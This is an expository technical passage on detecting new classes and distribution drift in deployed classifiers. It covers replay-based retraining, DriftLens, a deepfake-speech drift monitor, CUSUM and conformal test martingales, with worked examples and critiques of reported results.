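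### Retraining after an alarm

Once someone has identified the frogs, the network has to learn to classify them without getting worse at the old classes. It uses the same weights for every class, so training on frogs alone changes those weights and can ruin its performance on airplanes. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is experience replay, which stores some old examples and mixes them with the new ones during training.

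AdaDeepStream uses a form of replay. After an alarm, it adds the labelled window and the two windows before it to a buffer that holds the last five such groups. The earlier windows may already contain frogs, so a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has just learned from the labelled window, labels their images. For each class in the buffer, AdaDeepStream draws up to 100 stored images. It then trains a copy of the network on all of these for three passes, changing only the final classification layers, and replaces the original with the copy. Because the earlier layers stay fixed, training is quick and the network keeps its old features, but it can't develop new ones for frogs. Classes that haven't appeared recently get no replay, so the network may forget them. Chambers deliberately accepts this, on the view that a stream classifier needn't remember every past class.

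The main experiments used VGG16 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, with two new classes and eight or ten known ones. The new classes arrived in seven patterns, including abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurring ones. The table shows the published accuracies after retraining, averaged over the seven patterns. CPE (CNN-based Prototype Ensemble) learns an embedding in which each class forms a tight group, and retrains after collecting 1,000 items that fit none of these groups. RSB (Reactive Subspace Buffer) replays examples from clusters that it updates as the stream changes.

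| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaDeepStream | 72.7% | 65.8% | 79.6% | 72.7% |
| Experience replay | 52.4% | 28.6% | 55.1% | 45.4% |
| CPE | 45.5% | 12.4% | 89.0% | 49.0% |
| RSB | 40.5% | 13.1% | 69.5% | 41.0% |

Chambers reports that AdaDeepStream outperformed experience replay by 27 percentage points and CPE by 24. CPE was better on Fashion-MNIST, where the classes are easier to separate.

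The comparison with experience replay doesn't test detection, because both methods used AdaDeepStream's alarms and differed only in how they retrained the network. It was also slightly uneven, because experience replay received only the labelled windows, whereas AdaDeepStream kept training in the background with labels from its nearest-neighbour classifier.

The results also depend heavily on when the alarms come. The table uses DS-CBIR. With JSDL, AdaDeepStream's average is almost the same, at 72.4%, but experience replay rises to 58.6%, which halves the gap between them. Learning without Forgetting, which keeps no old images and instead trains the network to preserve its previous outputs, changes even more, averaging 19% with DS-CBIR and 54% with JSDL. At 19%, it might have been better to leave the network alone, but the comparison doesn't include a network without retraining.

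STUDD's experiments include a baseline model that is never updated, and they show that retraining can make results worse. On a stream of outdoor objects, the baseline scored a kappa of 0.44 and STUDD scored 0.38, even though STUDD used 50% more labels. Each alarm replaced the old model with one trained on only the latest 500 items, too few to cover 40 kinds of object well.

AdaDeepStream took 8.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 7.1 for experience replay and 545 for CPE. Retraining took 7.69 seconds, compared with seven minutes for CPE. At full speed, about 900 images would pass through the old network during retraining.

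However, its accuracy varied widely, from 43% to 96% across the 21 combinations of collection and arrival pattern. Chambers reports that it had the largest standard deviation of all the methods, but the printed value, 0.684, must be a mistake, because accuracies between 0 and 1 can't vary that much over so many tests. The suggested cause of the variation is a feedback loop. If retraining goes badly, the network and the tree disagree more, which makes the next alarms less reliable and leads to more retraining on poorly chosen windows.

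In 2026, there is often an easier way to add a class, because many classifiers now use a large pretrained network, as the plankton and bird studies mentioned earlier did with DINOv2. If the network's weights stay frozen, an operator can store the mean embedding of some labelled frogs and give each new image the label of the nearest mean. Adding a mean doesn't alter the others, so this avoids catastrophic forgetting, although a toad may now be labelled a frog. The method works only if the frozen network already has features that distinguish the new class. Otherwise the network has to be trained, and stored examples are still useful. *Resilient Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) keeps such examples. Someone still has to supply the first correct labels, and a classifier that learns a "new class" from a false alarm will begin to assign items from real classes to it.

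## Comparing whole windows of embeddings

A single unusual embedding is weak evidence of a new class, but a shift in the average of 1,000 embeddings is much less likely to be due to chance. Some detectors therefore compare the distribution of a whole window of embeddings with that of the reference data instead of judging each input separately.

Suppose the embeddings of automobiles vary along one direction with a standard deviation of 1, and frogs, which the network labels "automobile", have the same spread but are centred one unit away. A detector that flags items more than two units from the automobile centre would flag about 5% of the automobiles and only 16% of the frogs. But if frogs make up a fifth of a window of 1,000 images, they move the window's mean by 0.2, whereas random variation would typically move it by about 0.03.

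The disadvantage is that the method can't raise an alarm until the window is full, and the alarm doesn't show which items caused it. If frogs start to appear halfway through a window of 1,000 images, that window contains only half their usual share. The first window with the full share ends 1,500 images after the first frog appeared.

### How DriftLens works

Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time*, present a detector of this kind called DriftLens. In the offline phase, it prepares the reference as follows:

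1. It passes the training data through the network and records each item's embedding and predicted label. For most of the networks tested, the embedding has 768 numbers.
2. It shortens the embeddings with PCA. It usually keeps 150 components for the whole dataset and, in a separate PCA for each predicted label, 75 components.
3. It computes the mean of the shortened embeddings and their covariance matrix, which records how much each component varies and how the components vary together. This amounts to describing the data as a Gaussian (normal) distribution. There is one Gaussian for the whole dataset and one for each predicted label.
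4. It draws 10,000 random windows from held-out data and measures how far each lies from the reference. It discards the largest 1% of these distances and uses the largest remaining one as the threshold. Each label gets its own threshold in the same way.

In the online phase, DriftLens computes the same means and covariances for each new window and raises an alarm if a distance exceeds its threshold. The whole-window distance shows whether the window has changed, and the per-label distances show which labels changed.

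DriftLens needs PCA because it computes a covariance matrix for every label, and a usable matrix for 768 numbers requires at least 768 items. But DriftLens can't detect a new class that differs from the known ones only in a direction that PCA discarded.

The distance between the reference b and a window w is

FDD(b, w) = ‖μ_b − μ_w‖² + Tr(Σ_b + Σ_w − 2(Σ_bΣ_w)^½)

where μ is a mean, Σ is a covariance matrix, and Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The first term measures how far the centre has moved and the second how much the spread has changed. Greco and colleagues call this the Fréchet distance, although strictly it is the square of that distance. In one dimension, with standard deviation σ, it becomes

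(μ_b − μ_w)² + (σ_b − σ_w)²

After an alarm, an operator can ask DriftLens for examples. It groups the window's embeddings with k-means, trying several numbers of clusters, and shows the items nearest to each centre. In one test, a network had been trained to recognise forests, glaciers, mountains, buildings and streets. Among the reference images labelled "glacier", one cluster showed glaciers in winter and the other in summer. After pictures of the sea arrived, one cluster showed glaciers in both seasons and the other showed the sea. An operator could tell from these clusters that the network needed a new class, whereas a cluster of blurred glaciers would suggest a problem with the camera.

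The clusters had a purity of 0.73 to 0.92, where purity is the share of items that belong to the majority kind (familiar or new) in their cluster. Purity can be this high even when the clusters don't separate the two kinds. For example, if 80% of the images labelled "glacier" really show glaciers, a single cluster containing all of those images has a purity of 0.8. Purity also fell in every test as new items became more common, which is what would happen if the clusters separated the two kinds poorly.

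### How a rare class gets diluted

Consider a reference with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a new class with the same spread centred at 4. Almost every item of this class looks unusual by itself. If the class makes up a share α of the window, the window has

mean = 4α and variance = 1 + 16α(1 − α)

With a share of 5%, the mean moves by 0.2 and the variance rises to 1.76, so the standard deviation is about 1.33. The distance is 0.2² + 0.33², or about 0.15. Most of that comes from the wider spread, because a few distant items affect the variance more than the mean.

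With a share of 1%, the mean moves by only 0.04 and the variance rises to 1.16. The class is five times rarer, but the distance drops to about 0.007, a twentieth of its earlier value, because both terms grow roughly with the square of α when the share is small.

Random variation also produces a distance. In this example, about 1% of unchanged windows of 1,000 items would have a distance above 0.007, which is about the distance that the new class produces. A detector with a threshold that allows 1% false alarms would therefore miss many of the windows that contain the new class. With 150 components the problem can be worse, because each component adds random variation, while the new class may differ in only a few.

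A larger window reduces the random variation but takes longer to fill. Scoring items separately avoids the dilution: in this example, a detector that flags anything more than three units from the centre would flag 84% of the new items and 0.3% of the known ones. Comparing windows is therefore most useful for a common class that looks only slightly different, while scoring single items is most useful for a rare class that looks very different.

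### Results on 17 tasks

Greco and colleagues tested DriftLens on 17 combinations of dataset and network, which they call use cases. Eight involve text, eight involve images and one involves audio.

Twelve of them withhold one or more whole classes from training: science and technology news, recreation newsgroups, the digits 8 and 9, pictures of the sea, and trucks. Another withholds only part of a class, which produces drift within a known class. The network learns "recreation" from posts about baseball and hockey, then receives posts about cars and motorcycles. The other four contain no new class and use blurred photographs, faces from ethnic groups absent from training, unfamiliar English accents, and biographies in which the usual gender of each occupation is reversed.

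The score for each use case is the harmonic mean of the share of unchanged windows that raise no alarm and the average detection rate when 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the window is new. A detector that always raises an alarm therefore scores zero. DriftLens had the best score in 15 of the 17 use cases when compared with four general tests for distribution change. The table shows some of its results for new classes, which Greco and colleagues tested with windows of 1,000 items. BERT and RoBERTa are text networks, and ViT (vision transformer) is a newer image network than VGG16.

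| New class | Network | False alarms | Detected at 5% | Detected at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology news | BERT | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| Recreation newsgroups | BERT | 16% | 78% | 100% |
| Recreation newsgroups | RoBERTa | 1% | 7% | 53% |
| Sea | ViT | 4% | 75% | 100% |
| Sea | VGG16 | 7% | 31% | 98% |
| Trucks | ViT | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Trucks | VGG16 | 0% | 7% | 70% |
| Digits 8 and 9 | VGG16 | 0% | 0% | 86% |

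When trucks made up 5% of the window, DriftLens always detected them in ViT's embeddings and almost never in VGG16's. None of the tests used a share between zero and 5%, so they don't show how well DriftLens detects a class that makes up 1% of a stream.

DriftLens lost twice, both times to maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two samples without assuming that they are Gaussian. The difference was small on blurred photographs. Both methods detected every blurred window, but DriftLens raised false alarms on 5% to 8% of the unchanged ones. The difference was larger on trucks with VGG16. In windows of 250 images with 15% trucks, DriftLens detected 20% of the changes and MMD detected 95%. DriftLens beat MMD only narrowly in the other two use cases with VGG16.

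Part of DriftLens's lead may come from its thresholds rather than the Fréchet distance. When BERT was used on newsgroup posts, two of the competing tests raised a false alarm on every unchanged window. They compared new posts with training data, which a network can embed differently from unseen data even when nothing has changed. DriftLens allows for this difference by setting its thresholds on held-out data.

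Greco and colleagues also tried other distances within DriftLens. The Fréchet distance had an average score of 0.95 over five use cases, compared with 0.76 for the Mahalanobis distance. Almost all of that gap comes from the newsgroups use case, where the Mahalanobis version always raised an alarm. Over the other four, the Fréchet distance averaged 0.97 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.95.

DriftLens took at most 0.2 seconds per window on a 2020 laptop and was at least five times faster than the other tests. These times exclude the time the network takes to compute the embeddings. The size of the reference set hardly affects DriftLens's speed in the online phase, because it stores only the set's means and covariances. But a small reference set can cause false alarms. When Greco and colleagues used only 80% of the 5,850 reference images in the truck test with ViT, the false alarm rate rose from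 3% to 28%.

The distance also followed the amount of change over time. Its rank correlation with the true share of changed items was 0.88 for sudden changes, 0.99 for incremental ones and 0.85 for recurring ones. The 0.85 is the maximum possible, because the true share in that test took only two values and ties limit the correlation. The same calculation gives limits of about 0.87 for sudden changes and 0.94 for incremental ones. The reported correlations exceed these limits, so those streams probably differed slightly from their description. The changes were large, with at least 20% of each changed window coming from the new data.

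### When a Gaussian hides the new class

A network that separates several classes usually produces several clusters of embeddings, which a single Gaussian describes poorly. Suppose airplanes are centred at −4 and automobiles at 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. An equal mix of the two has a mean of 0 and a variance of 17. If frogs, centred at 0, then make up 5% of the window, they are four standard deviations from both known classes, but the mean stays at 0 and the variance falls only to 16.2. The distance is about 0.01, which is less than random variation in the mean alone would typically add in a window of 1,000 embeddings.

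The Gaussians for separate labels can solve this problem. If the network labels half the frogs "airplane" and half "automobile", each group contains 5% frogs that are four standard deviations away, as in the earlier example, and the distance for each label is about 0.15.

They can also reduce dilution. Suppose a window of 1,000 images contains 50 frogs and 95 images from each of ten known classes. If the network labels every frog "automobile", frogs make up 34% of the images with that label, and the distance in the one-dimensional example rises from 0.15 to 3.2. If it spreads the frogs evenly over all ten labels, they still make up only 5% of each group, and random variation is larger because each group has just 100 images. The first case may be more typical, since the sea pictures in the tests mostly affected "glacier" and "mountain" and left "forest" nearly unchanged.

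Measuring distance separately for each label also helps when the known classes change in frequency. If airplanes rise from 50% to 80% of a stream, the whole-window distance can be much larger than it would be if a rare new class appeared. The separate distances for "airplane" and "automobile" would barely change as long as the network labels both correctly. Greco and colleagues used windows with nearly equal numbers of examples from each known class and acknowledge that real streams may not be so balanced.

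However, each label needs enough items. The smallest windows in the truck test had 250 images and nine known labels, or about 28 images per label, which is too few to estimate a full covariance matrix over 75 components.

Greco and colleagues conclude that the Gaussian assumption doesn't affect detection performance. Their results show that DriftLens often works well despite the assumption, but they don't rule out that the assumption reduces performance. It could explain MMD's better results on trucks with VGG16, but so could PCA.

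### A monitor for deepfake speech

Gaussians fitted to reference data can also score single inputs, which avoids dilution. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues, 2026) applies this to networks that classify recordings as genuine or fake. The monitor leaves the network unchanged and needs no labels for new recordings. It compares each recording's 1,024-number embedding with two references, one for the genuine training recordings and one for the fake ones.

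The comparison uses the Mahalanobis distance from an embedding z to a reference with mean μ and covariance Σ:

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

In one dimension, this is the number of standard deviations between z and the mean. In several dimensions, the distance can be unstable, because a tiny deviation produces a huge distance if the variance in its direction is almost zero. The monitor therefore replaces Σ with a weighted average of Σ (10%) and a matrix with the same variance in every direction (90%). For example, variances of 0.01 and 1.99 become 0.90 and 1.10, so the result is close to an ordinary distance.

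A recording counts as close to a reference if its distance is within the range of 95% of that reference's own training recordings. This gives three kinds of region:

- **Trusted:** the recording is close to only one reference, and the system accepts the network's label.
- **Ambiguous:** the recording is close to both references, and the monitor sends it for review.
- **Novel:** the recording is far from both references, and the monitor also sends it for review.

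Prokeš and colleagues tested four detectors, using two designs (AASIST and MHFA) that were each trained separately on two collections of recordings, ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5. They evaluated each detector on unseen recordings from both collections and on a third collection, In-the-Wild. In the table, the first number is the equal error rate, the detector's error rate at the threshold where it makes both kinds of mistake equally often. The second is the share of recordings that the monitor sent for review.

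| Training data | Design | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | AASIST | 0.1% / 17.9% | 10.9% / 23.2% | 7.0% / 75.5% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | MHFA | 1.4% / 21.0% | 17.5% / 20.3% | 7.3% / 58.3% |
| ASVspoof 5 | AASIST | 7.8% / 99.7% | 3.6% / 78.0% | 8.6% / 90.7% |
| ASVspoof 5 | MHFA | 18.2% / 95.1% | 4.4% / 81.1% | 18.2% / 79.5% |

The monitor greatly reduced the share of fakes that the system accepted as genuine without review. For the MHFA detector trained on ASVspoof 5, this share fell from 61.72% to 0.02% on In-the-Wild. Sending the same proportion of recordings for review at random would have left about 13%. For the AASIST detector trained on ASVspoof 5, the share fell from 59.43% to 0.15% on ASVspoof 2019, but the monitor sent 99.7% of all recordings for review, and choosing that many at random would have done about as well.

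The review rate was a poor guide to the network's error rate. The error rate of the MHFA detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 rose from 1.4% to 17.5% when it moved to ASVspoof 5, but the monitor sent slightly fewer recordings for review.

This happened because genuine recordings also drift. Many genuine recordings in ASVspoof 5 had moved from the genuine reference into the region of known fakes, where the monitor accepted the network's wrong label. Prokeš and colleagues suggest that varied recording conditions and audio compression are partly responsible. The same variety may explain why the monitor sent about 80% of ASVspoof 5 recordings for review even when the network had trained on that collection.

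Every recording in these tests is either genuine or fake, so no new class appears. A new voice-cloning tool produces a new kind of fake, much like a new form of fraud in a stream that already has the label "fraud". An alert shows that a recording is unfamiliar, but a person has to find out whether the cause is a new tool or a different microphone.

### Learning an embedding from the stream

DriftLens and the speech monitor both depend on features that the deployed network learned for its own task. Wan, Liang and Yoon (2024), in *Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy*, instead train a separate network, the encoder, on the stream itself. Their method divides a sliding window into short blocks and describes each block by the mean of its items' embeddings. The maximum concept discrepancy between distributions P and Q is

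MCD(P, Q) = max ‖mean of f(x) under P − mean of f(x) under Q‖

where the maximum is over functions f that can't change faster than a fixed rate. Since nobody can search all such functions, the encoder serves as an approximation to the best one.

For each new window, the method compares the latest block with the one before it and raises an alarm if the distance between their means exceeds a threshold. It sets this threshold from distances between random samples of the same block. Then it updates the encoder, training it to give similar means to samples from the same block and different means to samples from blocks that are far apart in time. It also adds random noise to some samples and trains the encoder to separate them from the originals.

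A learned embedding can reveal changes that a Gaussian doesn't capture. In the example with frogs between airplanes and automobiles, the encoder could learn a feature active only in the empty space. The mean of that feature would rise when frogs arrived, even though the mean and variance of the original data barely changed. The change would still be diluted, because a class that makes up 5% of a block can move the mean by only 5% of the difference between its own mean and that of the known classes.

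Wan and colleagues tested the method on seven synthetic and four real streams, using F1 among other measures. On a synthetic stream with sudden changes, its F1 was 1.00, compared with 0.48 for the best alternative. With incremental changes, its F1 was 0.44, compared with 0.71 for MMD. Almost all its alarms for incremental changes were correct, but it missed many changes, probably because a sliding reference adapts to slow changes. These could include a new class that arrives gradually.

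Results on real data were weaker. The method scored 0.59 on insect-sensor readings with sudden changes, compared with 0.53 for the best alternatives. On recordings of brain activity, it scored 0.23, compared with 0.64 for a version of MMD with a learned comparison function. But it did slightly better on another measure that also counts true negatives.

The encoder can detect differences that the deployed network ignores, which could help when the network gives frogs and automobiles the same embedding. But it may raise alarms about changes that don't affect the network's labels. Because it compares neighbouring blocks, its alarm stops once frogs are equally common in both, even if the network still labels every frog "automobile".

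## Deciding when to raise an alarm

Distances, reconstruction errors and disagreement rates fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so a detector needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. A common rule limits the chance of a false alarm in a single test, but a monitor repeats the test for as long as the model is in use. If an operator runs independent daily tests at the 5% level for 30 days and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. DriftLens's usual threshold allows false alarms on about 1% of windows, which gives about a 63% chance of at least one in 100 independent windows.

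A stricter significance level only postpones the problem of false alarms. Testing at 0.17% each day keeps the chance of at least one false alarm below 5% over the first 30 days, but that chance rises to about 46% over a year.

### CUSUM and the average run length

E. S. Page proposed CUSUM (short for cumulative sum) in 1954. The Page–Hinkley test in STUDD is a variant of it. In its basic form, CUSUM requires the distribution p of the data before the change and the distribution q after it. It starts at zero and updates a total C with each input x:

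Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + log(q(xₜ)/p(xₜ)))

An input that is more likely after the change than before it raises C, and any other input lowers it. C never falls below zero, so a long period without change doesn't delay CUSUM's detection of a change the way it delays DDM's.

In the earlier example, two models disagree on 5% of inputs until frogs make up a tenth of the stream, and on 10% after that. Each disagreement adds log(0.10/0.05), or 0.69, to C, and each agreement subtracts 0.054. Before the frogs appear, C tends to fall and stays near zero. Afterwards it gains about 0.021 per input on average, so it takes roughly 450 inputs to reach a threshold of 9.2.

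That threshold is log 10,000, which guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000. The average run length is the mean number of inputs before a false alarm when nothing changes. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that a long average can hide early false alarms. For example, a detector that raises a false alarm on the first input half the time and after 20,000 inputs otherwise has an average run length of about 10,000. Their own detector also limits the chance of a false alarm within the first m inputs to m divided by the guaranteed run length. Here, that chance is at most 5% for the first 500 inputs.

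Any detector with a finite average run length will eventually raise a false alarm. A stronger aim is to keep the chance of ever raising one below, say, 5%. A detector that meets this aim has an infinite average run length, because on more than 95% of unchanged streams it never raises an alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend the stronger aim when false alarms have very serious consequences, and the average run length when an occasional one is tolerable.

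### Testing by betting

Statisticians can achieve the stronger aim by imagining a gambler who bets that the stream has changed. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and places a bet before each input arrives. The bets must be fair if nothing has changed, meaning that the gambler's wealth stays the same on average.

In the frog example, the gambler could bet that the disagreement rate has risen from 5% to 10%. Each disagreement then doubles the gambler's wealth, and each agreement multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. If the rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × (0.90/0.95) = 1, so the bet is fair.

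Ville's inequality (1939) states that if nothing has changed, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Suppose a gambler had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20 and stopped betting there. Their average final wealth would be more than 20 × 0.05 = 1, but fair bets can't raise the average above the starting wealth of 1. A detector that raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if the operator checks it after every input.

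Suppose that after a change, each input multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.2. Wealth is 18.5 after 16 inputs and 22.2 after 17, so the alarm sounds on the 17th. If losing bets had already reduced the gambler's wealth to 0.1, the alarm would not sound until the 30th input.

The gambler's actual wealth grows less steadily. When frogs make up 10% of the stream, the logarithm of this wealth grows by an average of 0.021 per input, so the alarm takes about 145 inputs if the gambler starts betting when the frogs arrive. This growth rate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions, and no fair bet on the same data gives a higher average. Betting controls false alarms, but it can be slow to detect a rare class. If frogs make up only 1% of the stream, the disagreement rate rises to 5.5%, and even the best bet takes almost 12,000 inputs to raise the alarm.

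### Conformal test martingales

The gambler in this example knows the exact disagreement rate before the change. In practice, nobody knows the exact distribution of a network's scores, so the gambler has to bet on their ranks instead. This is the idea behind conformal test martingales, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003. (A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, like wealth under fair bets.) They work as follows:

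1. A fixed function turns each input into a score, such as the network's confidence.
2. The detector adds the score to a pool of earlier scores and computes its rank p, which is the share of the pool that lies below it. It breaks ties at random.
3. The detector multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + η(p − 0.5). The gambler must choose η, between −2 and 2, before seeing p.

If nothing has changed, the ranks are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. Their average is 0.5, so the bet is fair. With η = 1, a rank of 0.7 multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.2. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) proposed using such martingales to decide when a model needs retraining.

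After a change, new scores fill the growing pool, so later ones rank lower on average. Suppose the pool contains 1,000 scores, and every later score is higher than all of them. The first new score gets the highest possible rank. After 1,000 new scores, the next one has an average rank of only 0.75, because half the pool is now new. After 9,000, the average is 0.55, and the gambler earns little from each bet. Shaer, Bar and colleagues call this test-time contamination in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (2026). *Conformal testing in a binary model situation* (2021) describes the same effect in a related test on zeros and ones, where the later data gradually become "the new normal".

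### Keeping the reference data fixed

Ranking every new score against the same reference data makes the bets unfair. Suppose the reference scores happen to be slightly low, so later scores have an average rank of 0.51 even though nothing has changed. A gambler who keeps betting on high ranks will make money, so a false alarm becomes almost certain in the long run.

Shaer and colleagues remove this profit by charging a penalty on every bet. Apart from a constant that keeps wealth from becoming negative, the multiplier is

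1 + η(p − 0.5) − |η|ε, where ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

Here n is the number of reference scores and δ is the accepted risk that their distribution differs from the true one by more than ε. With 1,000 reference scores and δ = 0.1, ε is about 0.039, so betting on high ranks is profitable only if the average rank exceeds about 0.539.

The 5% limit on false alarms holds only if the reference data are accurate to within ε. Including the 10% risk that they are not, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14.5%. Some such risk is unavoidable in a useful test. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) proves that a test that kept the 5% limit for every possible reference set and distribution would have at most a 5% chance of detecting a real change.

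Shaer and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with artificial corruptions such as blur and noise. With at least 500 reference images, the method detected the corruptions faster than the growing pool did.

However, the penalty can hide a rare class completely. Even if every frog scores higher than every vehicle, a 5% share of frogs raises the average rank only to 0.525. With 1,000 reference scores, the bets would lose on average until frogs made up roughly 8% of the stream. Detecting a 1% share would take about 60,000 reference scores.

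Kuang and Xia avoid the penalty by calculating the exact probability of each rank. Three reference scores leave four slots for a new score: below all three, above all three, or in one of the two gaps. At first each slot has a probability of 1/4. If the first new score lands in the top slot, the probability that the next one does too rises to 2/5, because the first result suggests that the top slot covers more of the distribution than the others. Gamblers who bet on the top slot again get odds based on 2/5, so they don't profit unfairly from repeated high ranks.

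In simulations with 1,000 reference scores, Kuang and Xia's test needed 10% to 23% fewer inputs than Shaer and colleagues' method to detect 80% of changes. The gap was much larger with small reference sets. With 30 clean CIFAR-10 reference images, Kuang and Xia's test needed 23 corrupted images to reach 80%, while Shaer and colleagues' penalized method needed 3,757. But adjusting the odds also weakens the evidence as the stream continues, and Kuang and Xia's bound on the detection delay grows roughly with the square root of the time before the change.

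They also prove that a small reference set limits the power of every test that works for any distribution. With 20 reference scores, no such test at the 5% level can have more than a 72% chance of detecting a shift of half a standard deviation in normally distributed scores, however long it runs. This is because even an endless stream, which would reveal the new distribution exactly, adds no information about the old one.

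### Changes after a long quiet period

A new class may appear only after thousands of ordinary inputs. During this quiet period, no fair bet makes money on average, and with the penalty, almost any bet loses money on average. A gambler who always makes the same bet must recover these losses after the new class appears, so the delay in raising an alarm grows in proportion to the length of the quiet period. Shaer and colleagues reduce the losses by cancelling small bets. But the rule that sets the size of the bets learns from the whole stream, so it is slow to increase them after a long quiet period.

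*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) solves this by dividing the initial wealth among many gamblers, one for each input at which a change might begin. Each gambler holds their share until that input arrives, then starts betting without using any earlier data. The gambler who starts just after the change therefore still has their full share, and their bets are not influenced by data from before the change. The initial shares add up to 1, so Ville's inequality still applies to the total wealth.

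Each gambler divides their money among three assets: cash, a bet on high ranks and a bet on low ranks. They use a "universal portfolio", which averages all fixed ways of dividing the money and gives more weight to those that would have earned more since the gambler started. The operator then doesn't have to tune settings such as the cutoff for cancelling small bets.

Later gamblers receive smaller shares of the initial wealth, and the one who starts after 8,000 quiet inputs has about a millionth of it. If each input after the change multiplies this gambler's money by 1.2, the money reaches 20 after 92 inputs. For the gambler who starts after 80,000 quiet inputs, it would take 107. The delay grows with the logarithm of the quiet period, so making that period ten times longer adds only 15 inputs.

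In a simulation where the mean score rose by one standard deviation, Shaer and colleagues' older method took a median of 24 inputs to detect an immediate change and 216 to detect one that came after 4,000 unchanged inputs. Restarting portfolios took 22 and 54. In 1,100 unchanged streams of 4,500 inputs, the restarting portfolios raised two false alarms and the older method raised three.

#### Why the delay must grow

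Liu and colleagues also prove that this logarithmic growth is unavoidable for any detector that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, even one that knows both distributions exactly. If a long stretch of the stream is divided into 100 short windows and nothing changes, the chances that the alarm falls in each window add up to at most 5%, so in at least one window the chance is 0.05% or less. If the change happens at the start of that window, the detector needs very strong evidence to raise an alarm before the window ends.

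With 1,000 windows instead of 100, at least one window has a false-alarm chance of 0.005% or less, so the evidence there must be ten times stronger. In the betting example, each input multiplies the evidence by 1.2, so detection with ten times as many windows takes about 13 more inputs, whether the starting point is 100 windows or 100,000.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas had proved a similar result a month earlier. They showed that when a change comes after a large number of inputs T, the shortest possible detection delay is about log T divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and that a restarting method with a growing pool achieves it. CUSUM's worst-case delay doesn't grow with the time before the change, but CUSUM controls only the average run length. An operator who wants a lifetime limit on false alarms must therefore accept slower detection late in the stream.

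#### Results on corrupted photographs

Liu and colleagues also tested their method on ImageNet-C, using 15 kinds of corruption at the highest severity. The score was the entropy of a pretrained image network's output probabilities, which is high when the network is unsure. The table shows the median number of corrupted images before an alarm.

| Reference images | Method | No clean images first | After 1,000 clean images | After 8,000 clean images |
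|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Restarting portfolios | 17 | 42 | 51 |
| 1,000 | Fixed reference with older betting rule | 67 | 85 | 245 |
| 1,000 | Growing pool | 75 | 78 | 264 |
| 100 | Restarting portfolios | 30 | 91 | 115 |
| 100 | Fixed reference with older betting rule | 83 | 131 | 388 |
| 100 | Growing pool | 93 | 81 | 251 |

The two older methods place no bets on about the first 50 images, which explains most of their disadvantage when the corruption starts immediately. They are also at a disadvantage when the corruption starts after 8,000 clean images, which the initial wait can't explain. In that case, with 1,000 reference images, the restarting portfolios detected 82% of the corruptions within 100 images, while the other methods detected none that quickly.

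A growing pool can still be better when reference data are scarce, because clean images from the stream add to it. With 100 reference images and 8,000 clean stream images, the growing pool detected every corruption within 2,000 images, while the restarting portfolios detected 92%.

These tests corrupted every image after the change, so they don't show how quickly the method would detect a new class that makes up a few percent of the stream. The method also needs a lot of memory on long streams. Its fast version processed 12,000 inputs in 43 seconds but used 7.8 gigabytes of memory, and Liu and colleagues estimate that a computer with 32 gigabytes could handle about 20,000 inputs in one run. The operator would then have to start a new run, with a new 5% chance of a false alarm.

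### Adapting to harmless changes

A monitor that reacts to every change in the inputs will also react to harmless ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, and the training data included many of them, the model should still work, so the monitor should not raise an alarm.

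WATCH runs two martingales at once. The main one monitors the model's errors, so it needs labels. The second monitors only the inputs, using each input's distance from its nearest neighbours as the score. When the second detects a change, the main one starts reweighting its reference data. If young adults have become twice as common relative to other patients, each young adult in the reference data counts twice as much. The ranks then stay evenly spread, as long as the weights are accurate and the relationship between inputs and labels hasn't changed.

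The two martingales also help to diagnose the cause of a change:

- If only the input martingale rises, the inputs have changed mildly and WATCH has adapted.
- If both rise, the inputs have changed too much for reweighting to work, perhaps because the patients are much older than those in the training data.
- If only the main martingale rises, the relationship between inputs and labels has changed. For example, a new microbe may be especially dangerous to children.

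In one test, Prinster and colleagues brightened some photographs in a CIFAR-10 stream. When the change was slight and more than half the photographs were normal, an ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm but WATCH didn't. WATCH raised an alarm when the brightening was strongest and only 30% of the photographs were normal.

Adapting to harmless changes barely slowed WATCH down. On medical spending records in which the relationship between inputs and labels changed, it took an average of 116 items to raise an alarm, compared with 115 for an ordinary martingale. A method that directly tracked how often the model's prediction ranges missed the true value took 537.

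The theorem behind WATCH needed a correction after publication. Its limit on false alarms requires the assumption that each new item can depend on which items came before it, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues had left out this assumption, but it holds in the setting of their experiments.

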